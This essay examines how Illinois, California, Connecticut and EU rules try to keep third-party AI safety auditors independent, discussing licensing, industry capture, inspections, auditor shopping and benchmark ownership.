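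The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their highest-risk models. A developer is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it looked early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, also has a way to handle disputes over access that Illinois law lacks. Researchers must show that the data they request is necessary and proportionate, and a company that objects can propose an alternative. Illinois entitles auditors to everything "reasonably necessary" but names nobody to settle disputes over what that includes. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides.

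### Whether a licence keeps a verifier honest

The best argument for licensing is that a licence can be revoked. The possibility of revocation raises L in the inequality G > p × L, because a verifier that loses a compulsory licence loses every client at once. Evaluators can write excellent conflict-of-interest policies for themselves, but they are unlikely to impose a penalty as severe as closure if they break them.

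The threat deters misconduct only if someone is likely to notice it. California's agency will rely on complaints about registered auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose regular inspections of randomly chosen audits, high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints, much as the American accounting regulator inspects financial audits. They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, where supervisors can mix invented cases into the normal workload to see whether staff catch known errors. An auditor would notice a fake AI company, so this method could not test an entire audit, but it might work for smaller tasks, such as grading transcripts of a model's behaviour.

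In Illinois, the public will see at least part of every audit, but nobody can remove a bad auditor. California has that power, though it may never see the audit. From 2029, the two laws could complement each other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, apart from the audit, the Illinois Act generally follows California's rules for developers, so one audit might cover both states' requirements. Anyone who read the published Illinois report could then complain to California about the auditor.

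The industry could capture a licensing body, which needs people who understand frontier AI, many of whom have worked for the companies. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and company staff often share friends and a way of thinking about risk, which could make a regulator sympathetic to the industry even without bribery. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside AI safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they will be advising on who may judge their employers. The law doesn't say how many seats they get.

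Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. This would protect it from political swings and let it pay competitive salaries. It would need funding, and a compulsory pooled fee would make it less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

Companies can also influence what verifiers look for. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois Act, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). The Act addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress uses nearly the same figures. Neither fact proves capture, since a company can support a good law and those are plausible definitions of a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues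 object that this focus neglects everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants, and they want verifiers to examine the businesses that use AI as well as the few that build the largest models. Their case is reasonable, but the wider scope would also create far more work for evaluators, including the organisations that Kalkar and colleagues work for.

There are too few AI verifiers. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois Act describes "a profession that does not exist", and Kalkar and colleagues agree that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. The shortage makes it harder to remove a verifier. If Connecticut approves its maximum of five and then expels one, it loses a fifth of its capacity, so the commissioner may prefer to give a private warning. Tighter independence rules would make the shortage worse, at least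 at first. California's limit on former employees seems a sensible compromise because it lets people with inside experience return to auditing after twelve months.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted a top rating for risky securities could go to another rating agency if the first refused. AI developers in Illinois will also choose and pay their own auditors, so they could shop for a lenient one in the same way.

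This can go wrong even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious gap in a developer's safety controls. A developer that picks one at random has a 20% chance of passing. If it can sound out all five and hire one that sees no problem, its chance is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The calculation treats the five verifiers' mistakes as independent. If they all think alike, the developer gains less by shopping around, but only because the verifiers tend to miss the same gaps.

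The Illinois Act does not stop a developer from doing this, or require it to disclose which auditors it consulted or dismissed. Requiring developers to publish those names would be an easy improvement. Having a third party assign the auditors would be better, but it would need a new law.

### Leaderboards, test sets and other resources outside these laws

These four laws would not require changes from most of the custodians whose conflicts have caused disputes. Running a leaderboard, publishing test scores, distributing testing software and giving grants do not by themselves require a licence or an auditor. OpenAI will need an audit in Illinois if it meets the Act's definition of a large developer, but the auditor will check its handling of catastrophic risks, not its ownership of FrontierMath.

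SB 813 offers an indirect way to examine who is behind a benchmark, because an applicant for designation must list the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. If an applicant proposed to judge Meta's chatbots with Scale's crisis-support test, the agency could ask who owns Scale and who has seen the private half of the conversations. The law doesn't require the agency to ask or Scale to answer. The agency could then refuse to designate a verifier that relied on the test, but Scale could keep publishing its rankings.
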